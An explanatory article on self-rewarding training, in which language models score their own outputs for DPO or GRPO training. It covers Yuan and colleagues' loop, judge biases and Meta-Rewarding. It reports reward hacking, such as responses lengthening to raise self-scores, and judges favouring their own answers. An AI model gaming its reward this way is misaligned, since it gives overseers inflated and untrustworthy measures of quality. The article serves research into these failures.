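# Self-rewarding language and vision-language models: how a model's own judgements become its training reward

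## What does it mean for a model to reward itself?

Self-rewarding training is a family of methods in which a language model scores its own outputs and a training algorithm uses those scores to change the same model. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A vision-language model also produces text but takes images as well as text as input. Developers first pretrain these models to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Later stages teach them to follow instructions, reason through problems or avoid harmful replies. Many of these stages use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses and receives a numerical reward for each. The reward usually depends on human opinion, a file of correct answers or a separate model, but in self-rewarding training it comes from the model being trained.

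### Policies, rollouts and rewards

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A model with weights $\theta$ produces response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. A *rollout* is one complete response sampled from the policy during training, including any reasoning before the final answer. A *reward* $r(x,y)$ is the number assigned to that response, and training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the average reward.

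The adjustment works through an *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse a rollout did than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the rollout's tokens more likely next time, and a negative one makes them less likely. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the source of the reward, which determines what counts as good, from the optimiser, which determines how far the policy moves in response. Because the two are independent, self-rewarding methods could reuse optimisers first built for human labels and answer keys.

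### From human rankings to a reward model

No program can check whether a travel tip or a consoling letter is any good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) handles such cases by training a second network to imitate human opinion. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the method that later work treats as standard. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for supervised training and then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Nine ranked responses yield 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse response. The ranking data covered some 33,000 prompts.

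The team used these pairs to train a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. Its training assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the network's weights to maximize the probability of the contractors' recorded choices.

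The team then used the frozen reward model to score new responses to 31,000 further prompts without human review, and updated the policy on those scores with proximal policy optimization (PPO). This saves much labour, but the frozen model only estimates what a few dozen people liked. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of four groups of contractors, the models predicted a fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time.

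### The KL penalty

An imperfect reward invites *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. The usual guard is a penalty on distance from the starting point. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, normally a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\left(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows large when the policy favours responses that the reference policy would almost never produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the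 price of drifting.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) has the best-known measurements of what happens as a policy drifts. In its experiments, a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human annotators while the policy trained against an imperfect imitation of it. The gold reward rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined, according to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026).

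The penalty limits how far a policy can move towards the flaws in a reward, but it doesn't repair them. Some recent training recipes omit it, including those for the open models OLMo 3 and Magistral (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). Magistral's training data contains only problems with checkable solutions, so a drifting policy has less room to exploit errors in the reward. Self-rewards, like reward models, are fallible estimates, so the case for some restraint is stronger when a model rewards itself.

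### Two optimisers: DPO and GRPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the penalised objective above, whose best policy has a known form: it multiplies each reference probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales. Turned around, this equation expresses the reward through the policy itself, as $\beta \log\left(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is intractable to compute, but it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Let $d_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the amount by which the policy's log-probability for a response exceeds the reference policy's. Putting the difference in rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula then gives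 the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[d_\theta(x,y_w) - d_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a dataset of *preference pairs*, each with a prompt $x$, a better response $y_w$ and a worse response $y_l$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that dataset. The policy $\pi_\theta$, the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the coefficient $\beta$ and the function $\sigma$ are as before. The loss falls when the policy raises the probability of the better response more than that of the worse one, both relative to the reference policy. Pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly have the largest effect on the weights. The formula uses only the order of the two responses, so scores of 5 and 1 produce the same training pair as scores of 5 and 4.

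Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps numerical rewards and draws fresh rollouts throughout training. PPO estimates its baseline with an additional network, the value model. GRPO dispenses with that network, which saves memory, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, and compares each rollout with others to the same prompt. For each prompt the policy produces a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage of rollout $i$ is

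$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where mean is the group's average reward and std its standard deviation, a measure of spread. When the reward judges the finished response, every token in the rollout receives the same advantage. The algorithm clips the update so that one batch cannot move the policy far, and it subtracts the KL penalty directly in the training objective. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question and a KL coefficient of 0.04.

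Suppose two of eight rollouts receive a reward of 1 and six receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the two receive advantages of about +1.73 and the six about −0.58. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing beyond the KL penalty. A judge that scores every response one point too high therefore does no harm under GRPO, but it must correctly identify which responses to a given prompt deserve more than the others.

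### The forms of self-reward

A *self-reward* is a reward that the model under training, or a copy of it, computes. The copy may stay fixed while the policy changes, in which case it is a *frozen judge*. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), for example, includes a baseline in which a frozen copy of the open model Qwen3.5-9B scores the policy's responses one at a time, without access to correct answers. Self-rewards take five main forms:

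- A written score: the model reads a prompt and a response and writes a grade. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, asked for a brief justification and a mark out of five.
- A comparison: the model reads two responses to one prompt and names the better, which yields a preference pair at once.
- A vote among samples: a program collects the final answers of many rollouts and rewards those that match the most common answer.
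- The model's own probabilities: the reward measures how confidently the model produced its tokens. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the log-probability of the whole response.
- A rubric verdict: the model checks a response against a written list of criteria, and the reward combines the results.

Scores, comparisons and rubric verdicts all rely on *LLM-as-a-judge*, which means prompting a large language model to evaluate text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of this practice as a cheap substitute for human evaluation of chatbots. It described pairwise comparison, grading single answers, and grading with a reference solution. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, while single grades can miss fine differences between responses.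 GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That result made it plausible to use a judge's verdicts as rewards, although the study tested judges only on finished models and did not use their verdicts to train a policy. Grading with a reference solution produces a different kind of reward because it adds an *outside signal*, information that does not come from the model in training.

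Authors disagree about what "self-rewarding" covers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, reserve it for judging in general domains, as in the work of Yuan and colleagues. They class votes and confidence measures as *unsupervised reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, where "verifiable" means that the task has a definite final answer that one could check, and "unsupervised" means that nobody supplies that answer. Others use the word more broadly. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) applies "self-rewarding reinforcement learning" to a method based on agreement among reasoning paths, and *Why Self-Rewarding Works* even classes its log-probability reward as LLM-as-a-judge. A finding about "self-rewarding" models may therefore concern written grades or token probabilities, depending on the paper.

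Yang and colleagues classify methods by the evidence behind the reward, and self-rewarding models fall between human-grounded and model-derived reward. Many still start from human demonstrations, answer human-written prompts or grade in a format that people designed. "Self" means that the model makes the judgements during training, though the standards it applies may come from people.

### Why train a model this way?

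The most obvious motive for self-reward is the cost of human labels. Yuan et al. point out that some competing models used more than a million human annotations. He et al. add that reliable labels become harder to obtain at any price as models approach expert level in specialised fields. Yuan et al. also argue that human performance may limit a reward model trained on human preferences, so a superhuman system would need superhuman feedback. This limit is probably above human performance, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could have written, but it applies once they can no longer tell which of two answers is better.

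The other motive is that a frozen reward model cannot improve while the policy does. Yuan and colleagues wanted a judge that gets better along with the model. There are other ways to update a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues note that one can collect new comparisons on the current policy and train a new reward model, and *DeepSeekMath* kept retraining its reward model on fresh policy samples mixed with 10% of older data. Self-reward is distinctive because it aims to improve the judge without new labels. A method that uses a frozen judge loses this advantage and only saves cost.

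Self-rewarding models have a short history. Reinforcement learning from human comparisons dates from 2017, when it was used on simulated robots and Atari games. The standard RLHF recipe for language models appeared in March 2022. Constitutional AI, in which a model judges responses by written principles, followed in December 2022, then DPO in May 2023 and the study of LLM judges in June 2023. The first iterative self-rewarding loop appeared in January 2024 and GRPO in February 2024. Vision-language versions also began in 2024. During 2025, researchers increasingly used votes, confidence measures and self-written questions as rewards or training material. Researchers in 2026 have turned to rubrics, better-calibrated judges and the limits of the approach.

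A model that rewards itself may reward its own mistakes. Suppose five of eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, three give the right one, and the model's judge approves the wrong one. GRPO then assigns about +0.77 to each wrong rollout and −1.29 to each right one, and the update makes the error more likely. He et al. find that rewards drawn from a model's own signals work when its initial confidence matches correctness and fail badly when it does not. For written judgements, the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that vague criteria or a biased judge may reward superficial compliance.

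Self-reward can work despite this objection, because a judge that is right more often than not can still push the policy in the right direction. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared several rewards under the same GRPO training on mathematics. After 100 steps, a policy trained on random rewards solved 72.8% of the MATH500 problems in a single attempt, barely above the untrained model's 72.2%. Policies trained with an ordinary judge with the same backbone reached 75.5%, compared with 76.8% for a judge with calibrated confidence and 76.9% for an answer key. The answer key did better than the calibrated judge on the harder AIME 2025 contest, at 13.1% against 10.8%, though that contest has only thirty problems. One hundred steps is also a short run, and in longer experiments by He and colleagues, accuracy under vote and confidence rewards rose and then fell.

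## How did the first self-rewarding language model work, and what did it achieve?

In January 2024, Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University published the first loop in which one language model wrote responses, graded them and trained on the grades, then repeated the process with the updated model. They began with the pretrained Llama 2 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, which they call M0. M1 is M0 after supervised training on human examples. M2 and M3 each come from training the previous model with DPO on preference pairs it produced. The paper counts M1 as the first iteration, so only two of its three iterations involve self-reward.

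### Seed data and the judging prompt

The seed data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations with several human-written replies to each prompt, ranked by people. The team used 3,200 English prompts and their top-ranked replies to teach the model to answer. A model fine-tuned only on these examples served as the baseline for later comparisons.

M1 also had to learn to judge responses, which required examples containing a prompt, a response, a written justification and a score out of five. Open Assistant has only human rankings of responses, so the team had the baseline model write the evaluations and kept those whose scores put the responses in the same order as the human rankings. Many responses received a 4, so they also removed some examples with that score. This left 1,630 examples for training and 541 for testing.

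The judging prompt is additive. A response earns one point for each of five qualities:

- It is relevant to the question, even if incomplete.
- It covers a substantial part of the question.
- It answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way.
- It is clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, comprehensive and well organised.
- It fits the user's question closely, reflects expert knowledge and contains nothing superfluous.

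The judge justifies its score in up to 100 words, then gives the total. In one training example from the published version of Yuan and colleagues' paper, a user asks "Who are you?" and the reply comes from a self-described enthusiastic human pretending to be an assistant. The reply receives 1 out of 5, with the single point awarded for relevance.

### One round of the loop

Each round has five steps:

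1. A language model writes new prompts in the style of the seed prompts, and a program filters out near-duplicates. For convenience the team used a separate chat model here.
2. The current model samples four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each response three times with the judging prompt. A program averages the three scores, because sampled grades vary from one attempt to the next.
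4. The response with the highest average becomes the better half of a preference pair and the one with the lowest becomes the worse half. If the two averages are equal, the program discards the pair.
5. DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ trains the current model on the pairs, which produces the next model.

The new model both answers and judges in the next round, so the judge also changes each round. The first round yielded 3,964 pairs from about 5,000 new prompts (about 79%), and the second yielded 6,942 from about 15,000 (about 46%). Ties are the only reason the paper gives for dropping a pair, so M2 probably gave its best and worst responses the same score more often than M1 did.

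### A worked example

Suppose a prompt asks how to keep basil alive indoors, and the model grades its four responses as follows. The scores are invented.

| Response | Three scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 |
| B | 3, 4, 4 | 3.67 |
| C | 2, 3, 2 | 2.33 |
| D | 4, 3, 3 | 3.33 |

A becomes the chosen response and C the rejected one. B and D play no further part. With $d_\theta$ again standing for the log-ratio of policy to reference policy, the DPO loss for this pair is

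$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(0.1\,[\,d_\theta(x,A) - d_\theta(x,C)\,]\big).$$

Before the first update, the policy and the reference policy are the same model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = -\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$. Suppose that, after some training, the log-ratio is +2 for A and −3 for C. The difference is 5, and multiplying it by 0.1 gives 0.5. The loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.5) \approx -\log 0.622 \approx 0.474$.

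A log-ratio of +2 makes A about 7.4 times as probable as it was, and −3 makes C about a twentieth as probable. Small changes to each token can produce these ratios, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If A has 200 tokens, raising the probability of each by about 1% gives a log-ratio of +2.

The basil pair changes the policy's parameters less as the policy learns the preference. In the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derived, the pair is weighted by $\sigma\big(0.1\,[d_\theta(x,C) - d_\theta(x,A)]\big)$, which is 0.5 at the start and about 0.38 after the update. Log-ratios of −1 for A and −6 for C would also give a loss of 0.474, although A, the chosen response, would then be less likely than before training.

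### Results

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins. MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to grade answers to multi-turn questions out of ten. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, and ARC-Challenge contains difficult science questions. Agreement is the share of response pairs that the model, as judge, ranked in the same order as people did.

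| Measure | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | – | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| MT-Bench, all questions | 6.85 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| MT-Bench, mathematics, code and reasoning | 3.93 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 50.72% | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |
| ARC-Challenge accuracy | 55.97% | 57.51% | 54.51% | 53.13% |
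| Average response length on AlpacaEval, in characters | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

M3's win rate was higher than those of Claude 2 (17.19%), Gemini Pro (16.85%) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.76%), all prominent commercial models at the time. It also beat Meta's chat version of Llama 2 70B, which scored 13.87% after training on far more human annotation. GPT-4 also evaluated the models in direct comparisons on 256 other prompts. M2 won 55.5% of its comparisons with M1 and lost 11.7%, while M3 won 47.7% against M2 and lost 12.5%. The rest were ties. M1 was level with the baseline, winning 30.5% and losing 30.9%, so learning to judge had neither helped nor harmed its answers.

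Because GPT-4 made all these judgements, Yuan and colleagues checked them by hand. For 50 prompts, three authors compared the baseline's response with each later model's, without knowing which model wrote which, and decided by majority vote. Each successive model had a larger advantage over the baseline, which matches GPT-4's ordering. However, the sample is small, and judges with no stake in the method would have been better.

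The improvement in judging attracted as much interest as the improvement in answers, because it suggested that each round could supply better training data to the next. Most of the gain in judging came before the loop began, when the seed examples of judging raised agreement by 13.6 points. The two rounds of self-reward added another 3.0 points, even though they contained no new judging examples. The team hypothesises that a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at following the instruction to judge. The judging test used human-written responses, whereas in the loop the judge had to rank four samples from one model, which usually differ less.

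Mathematics and reasoning improved little. Between M1 and M3, the MT-Bench score for those subjects rose by 0.34 from a low base, but accuracy fell by 2.6 points on GSM8K and 4.4 points on ARC-Challenge. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, fell from 35.48% to 31.86%. The authors describe such benchmark results as roughly maintained, which is fair for several of them compared with the baseline, but the self-reward rounds mostly lowered them. The authors note that the Open Assistant prompts contain little reasoning, and conclude that their approach mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has.

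Several of the same researchers soon tried a similar loop on reasoning with a different reward. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) marked a response as good if its final answer matched the answer key. Over four rounds, the chat version of Llama 2 70B improved from 55.6% to 81.6% on GSM8K. Iterated training on preference pairs can therefore teach a model of this size mathematics, so the weak point of the original loop was more likely the model's grading of its own responses, along with the choice of prompts.

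### Why pairs worked where good examples did not

Yuan and colleagues tried a simpler method that used only the highest-scoring responses. They expanded the seed data with 11,254 responses that the model had scored 5 out of 5, then repeated supervised training. The resulting model won 29% of its comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%. Adjusting the mixture of old and new examples did not help.

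A perfect score from M1 was a weak filter for choosing training responses. When a model trains on an unfiltered sample of its own responses, the updates cancel on average because the sample already follows the model's probabilities, so anything it learns must come from the filter. When M1 was tested as a judge, only 41.5% of the responses it scored 5 were also the human annotators' top choice. A random pick would have found the top choice about 35% of the time, since each test prompt had 2.85 responses on average. M1 was much better at telling which of two responses was better than at recognising an excellent one. It ordered pairs correctly 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

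The training objective matters too. Supervised training on a good response $y_w$ moves the weights along the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, which makes everything in the response more likely, good or bad. DPO also subtracts the gradient for a rejected response $y_l$, so features common to both responses largely cancel and the update concentrates on their differences.

Pang and colleagues observed this on GSM8K, where training only on correct solutions raised the probability of incorrect ones almost as much. Supervised training on the correct solutions did help here, raising accuracy from 55.6% to 65.2%, as one would expect when an answer key filters the solutions. Their first round of training on pairs reached 73.1%, using a loss with an added term that directly rewards the policy for raising the probability of the chosen response. Standard DPO on the same pairs, which lacks this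 term, reached only 61.8%, because the probability of the correct solutions fell along with that of the incorrect ones, as the DPO loss permits.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng, Ivison and colleagues argue that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when neither is better than what it already produces. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own responses, its average over eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 62.7. When they instead used DPO to train the original model to prefer those same responses to ones from a smaller 3B model, the average rose to 64.3. Reversing the preference gave an average of 63.2. The gain from DPO is small, but it must have come from the contrast, because the preferred responses were the same ones used in the first run.

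Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared fine-tuning on the top self-rated responses with training on preference pairs, using a self-rewarding loop on Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 5.96% to a peak of 7.33%, but it then fell below the starting point. Training on preference pairs raised it to 19.69%. Outside self-rewarding training, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) likewise found that methods that lower the probability of some responses generally outperform those that only imitate good ones.

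### Longer responses and other warning signs

Average response length on AlpacaEval more than doubled between M1 and M3, from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length correlates with estimated quality and may explain some of the gain. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a later attempt to train the judge as well, attributes the growth to pairing the highest-scored and lowest-scored responses when the judge favours long ones.

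DPO can greatly amplify such a bias. In a toy experiment, Geng and colleagues trained a 3B model to prefer responses with three bold section headings to responses with two. The model normally wrote about six headings per response, but after training it wrote 81. A judge that slightly favoured length could push a policy towards much longer answers in the same way.

Length probably does not explain all of the improvement. AlpacaEval has a length-controlled win rate, which corrects statistically for the evaluator's preference for longer text. In the rerun by Wang and colleagues, the original loop raised this rate from 8.73% to 19.92%, while average response length grew from 1,324 to 1,882. However, the rerun used a smaller, newer model, and its responses lengthened much less than M3's. Yuan and colleagues reported no length-controlled rate for M3, so how much of its gain came from length is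 unknown.

The gains also shrank with each round. The preprint stops at M3, but Yuan and colleagues added another round in the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. That round reached 22.97%, making the successive gains 5.44, 5.06 and 2.53 points. Yuan and colleagues expect the improvement to level off.

One likely reason is that the two responses in a pair become too similar. In a first-round pair printed in the published paper, both responses list the same eight tips for taking better photos with a phone, in nearly the same order, and the chosen one adds a closing remark about practice. Wang and colleagues found that the difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold over four rounds. The gradients of near-identical responses almost cancel, so the model learns little from DPO. Wang's team raised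 the final win rate from 19.69% to 29.44% by taking rejected responses from the initial model where these scored lower, and chosen responses from a more advanced model where these scored higher.

The judge's accuracy depended heavily on its prompt. Yuan and colleagues first tried a prompt from earlier work that also used a five-point scale but described each score as a separate category, as in a multiple-choice question. With that prompt, the baseline model agreed with human rankings on 26.6% of pairs, compared with 65.1% for the additive prompt. Its scores had a rank correlation of −0.18 with the human rankings, so it tended slightly to score the worse response higher. A model trained on those scores would have had little chance of improving. The team could detect the problem because it had human rankings for comparison.

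The training examples for the judge also mattered. When the team ran the loop from the baseline model, which had never seen such examples, the model often failed to give a score in the required format, and the scores it did give clustered around 4. The team therefore lost most of the pairs, with 541 left in the first round and 429 in the second. The resulting models still improved on the baseline, but they performed much worse than M2 and M3.

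Yuan and colleagues did no safety evaluation, and none of the five criteria in the judging prompt concerns harm. They suggested that a better judge might eventually catch more dangerous responses, but they did not test this. They also left open whether reward hacking could occur with their method. The growth in response length may be an example, since the self-reward may have risen partly because of extra length that users did not want.

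All of these results came from one base model and one source of seed data. Wang and colleagues extended them to other models by rerunning the original loop, although GPT-4o helped to prepare their judging examples. The loop raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 12.80% to 32.91% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 8.45% to 27.58% for Mistral-7B, but only from 2.86% to 3.42% for the 3B version of Llama. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* that small models improve under the loop when their self-scores agree well enough with an outside judge, and deteriorate when agreement falls below a threshold that varies with the model and the task. In their experiments, most of the deterioration occurred because the judge changed along with the policy, and freezing the judge greatly reduced it.

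## How reliable is a model as its own judge, and can the judge improve too?

In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the judge improved only slightly, as a by-product of training the policy. Later researchers measured model judges' errors, and several teams tried to train the judge as deliberately as the policy.

### Biases towards length, position and the judge's own text

Model judges tend to score longer text higher. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes another group's experiment in which long clinical answers kept high scores even when paired with unrelated questions. Judges also favour a response for its position in the prompt, which matters whenever they compare two responses.

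Both biases can grow when a model trains on its own judgements. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) had Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, compare its own responses, and used the results as rewards. Without a rule to control length, its summaries grew to an average of more than 1,000 tokens within a few iterations, compared with about 600 with the rule. When the team stopped swapping the order of the two responses, the judge came to favour whichever came second.

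Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above other text of equal quality. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve their high scores. The usual measure is the gap between a judge's scores for its own responses and its scores for other models' responses. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) criticises this measure because it doesn't separate bias from differences in quality.

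Ansari and colleagues got around this by holding the answer fixed. Eight current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote which. Let $r_{kqj}$ be the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer to question $q$, where 1 is best. The self-preference of model $j$ on that question is

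$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj},$$

the average rank from the seven other judges minus the rank from the model itself. If a model puts its answer third and the others put it at 4.22 on average, $D_{jq}$ is 1.22. That was also the average over the whole study, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.18 to 1.26, after a correction for the order of presentation. All eight judges favoured their own answers. The bias persisted when the team removed the scoring criteria, and telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced it by only 0.09 positions. In simulated consultations with patients it was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62.

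Self-preference therefore remains when quality is held constant. However, this measure only compares models with one another, so it can't show whether the judge or the other seven models ranked an answer correctly. Tasks with known answers make it possible to check this. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models favour their own answers more, but that much of this preference is justified because those answers are better. The harmful part, favouring their own wrong answers, persisted mainly on questions the judge couldn't solve itself. It decreased when judges reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

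A judge that cannot solve a problem may approve a wrong answer whichever model wrote it, so some apparent self-preference is incompetence rather than bias. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by comparing a judge's votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's. Only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, but these accounted for 89.6% of the total measured self-preference, so the bias is real but less widespread than earlier work reported.

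Detailed criteria don't remove self-preference either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether judges favour text simply because it is familiar. It measured familiarity by *perplexity*, which is low when a model assigns the text a high probability. Among the lowest-perplexity outputs, the self-preference ratio, where 1 means no bias, was still 1.48 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench but only 1.03 on the medical benchmark HealthBench. On LiveCodeBench, it reached 1.88 for outputs that the judge recognised as its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) had already found that self-preference rises linearly with a model's ability to recognise its own text.

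In self-rewarding training, all the responses usually come from one policy, so a fixed bonus for the model's own text cancels out. A bias toward low-perplexity text remains, because it favours the policy's typical samples over its unusual ones, regardless of quality. The judge's difficulty in assessing answers to problems it cannot solve also remains. Because the same model writes and judges the responses, the judge is least reliable on the prompts where the policy most needs correction.

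### Meta-Rewarding

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, which Wu, Yuan and colleagues published in July 2024, added training for the judge to the original loop. The same model writes responses as the *actor*, scores them as the *judge*, and compares two judgements of the same response as the *meta-judge*, picking the more accurate. The team fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the judging examples that Yuan and colleagues had built from human rankings, then ran four rounds with 5,000 prompts each.

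In each round the actor writes seven responses to a prompt, and the judge scores each response eleven times with the same five-point prompt as before. A program averages the scores and builds a preference pair for the actor. It also picks the response whose eleven scores vary most, because the judge is least certain there. The judge's training data come from the eleven judgements of that response:

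1. The meta-judge compares every pair of judgements twice, with the order swapped the second time. Eleven judgements make 55 pairs and 110 comparisons.
2. A program counts how often the judgement in first position wins and how often the one in second position wins. A win in first position then earns the weight $\omega_1 = \mathrm{wins}_{2}/(\mathrm{wins}_1+\mathrm{wins}_2)$, and a win in second position earns $\omega_2 = \mathrm{wins}_{1}/(\mathrm{wins}_1+\mathrm{wins}_2)$.
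3. The weighted wins of judgement $m$ over judgement $n$ form the entry $B_{mn}$ of a *battle matrix*.
4. The program converts the matrix into one Elo score $\varepsilon$ per judgement, named after the rating system for chess players, by maximising $\sum_{m,n} B_{mn} \log \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)$. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with judgements in place of responses.
5. The judgement with the highest Elo score becomes the better half of a preference pair and the one with the lowest becomes the worse half. The program drops pairs whose better half is too long.

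Suppose the judgement in first position wins 60% of comparisons. A win from first position counts as 0.4 and a win from second position as 0.6. A judgement that beats the other in both orders scores 1. If each wins only when it comes first, both score 0.4.

DPO trains the model on both kinds of pair in the first two rounds and on the actor's pairs alone in the last two.

The actor's pairs follow a new length rule. Instead of always taking the highest-scored and lowest-scored responses, the program treats all scores near the top as equally good and chooses the shortest response among them. Near the bottom it rejects the longest. The parameter $\rho$ sets the width of each band as a fraction of the range between the best and worst scores. Take five invented responses and $\rho = 0.4$, the value in the final round:

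| Response | Average score | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 2,400 |
| B | 4.0 | 1,500 |
| C | 3.5 | 1,800 |
| D | 3.0 | 2,100 |
| E | 2.5 | 900 |

The scores span 2 points, so each band is 0.8 wide. A and B fall in the top band (3.7 to 4.5), and the program chooses B because it is shorter. D and E fall in the bottom band (2.5 to 3.3), and the program rejects D because it is longer. The original rule would have preferred A to E and taught the model to write more. The new pair teaches it to prefer a good response of 1,500 characters to a mediocre one of 2,100.

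The team compared the method with plain self-rewarding, which also used a length rule but did not train the judge. The win rates below are length-controlled results on AlpacaEval 2.0. Agreement is measured against human rankings of Open Assistant responses.

| Model | Win rate, plain | Win rate, Meta-Rewarding | Agreement, plain | Agreement, Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 22.9% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
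| After judging examples | 25.5% | 25.5% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 61.5% | 63.0% |

The length rule kept responses from growing much, with the average going from 1,900 characters at the start to about 2,000 at the end. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, the score rose from 20.6% to 29.1% with judge training and to 27.3% without it.

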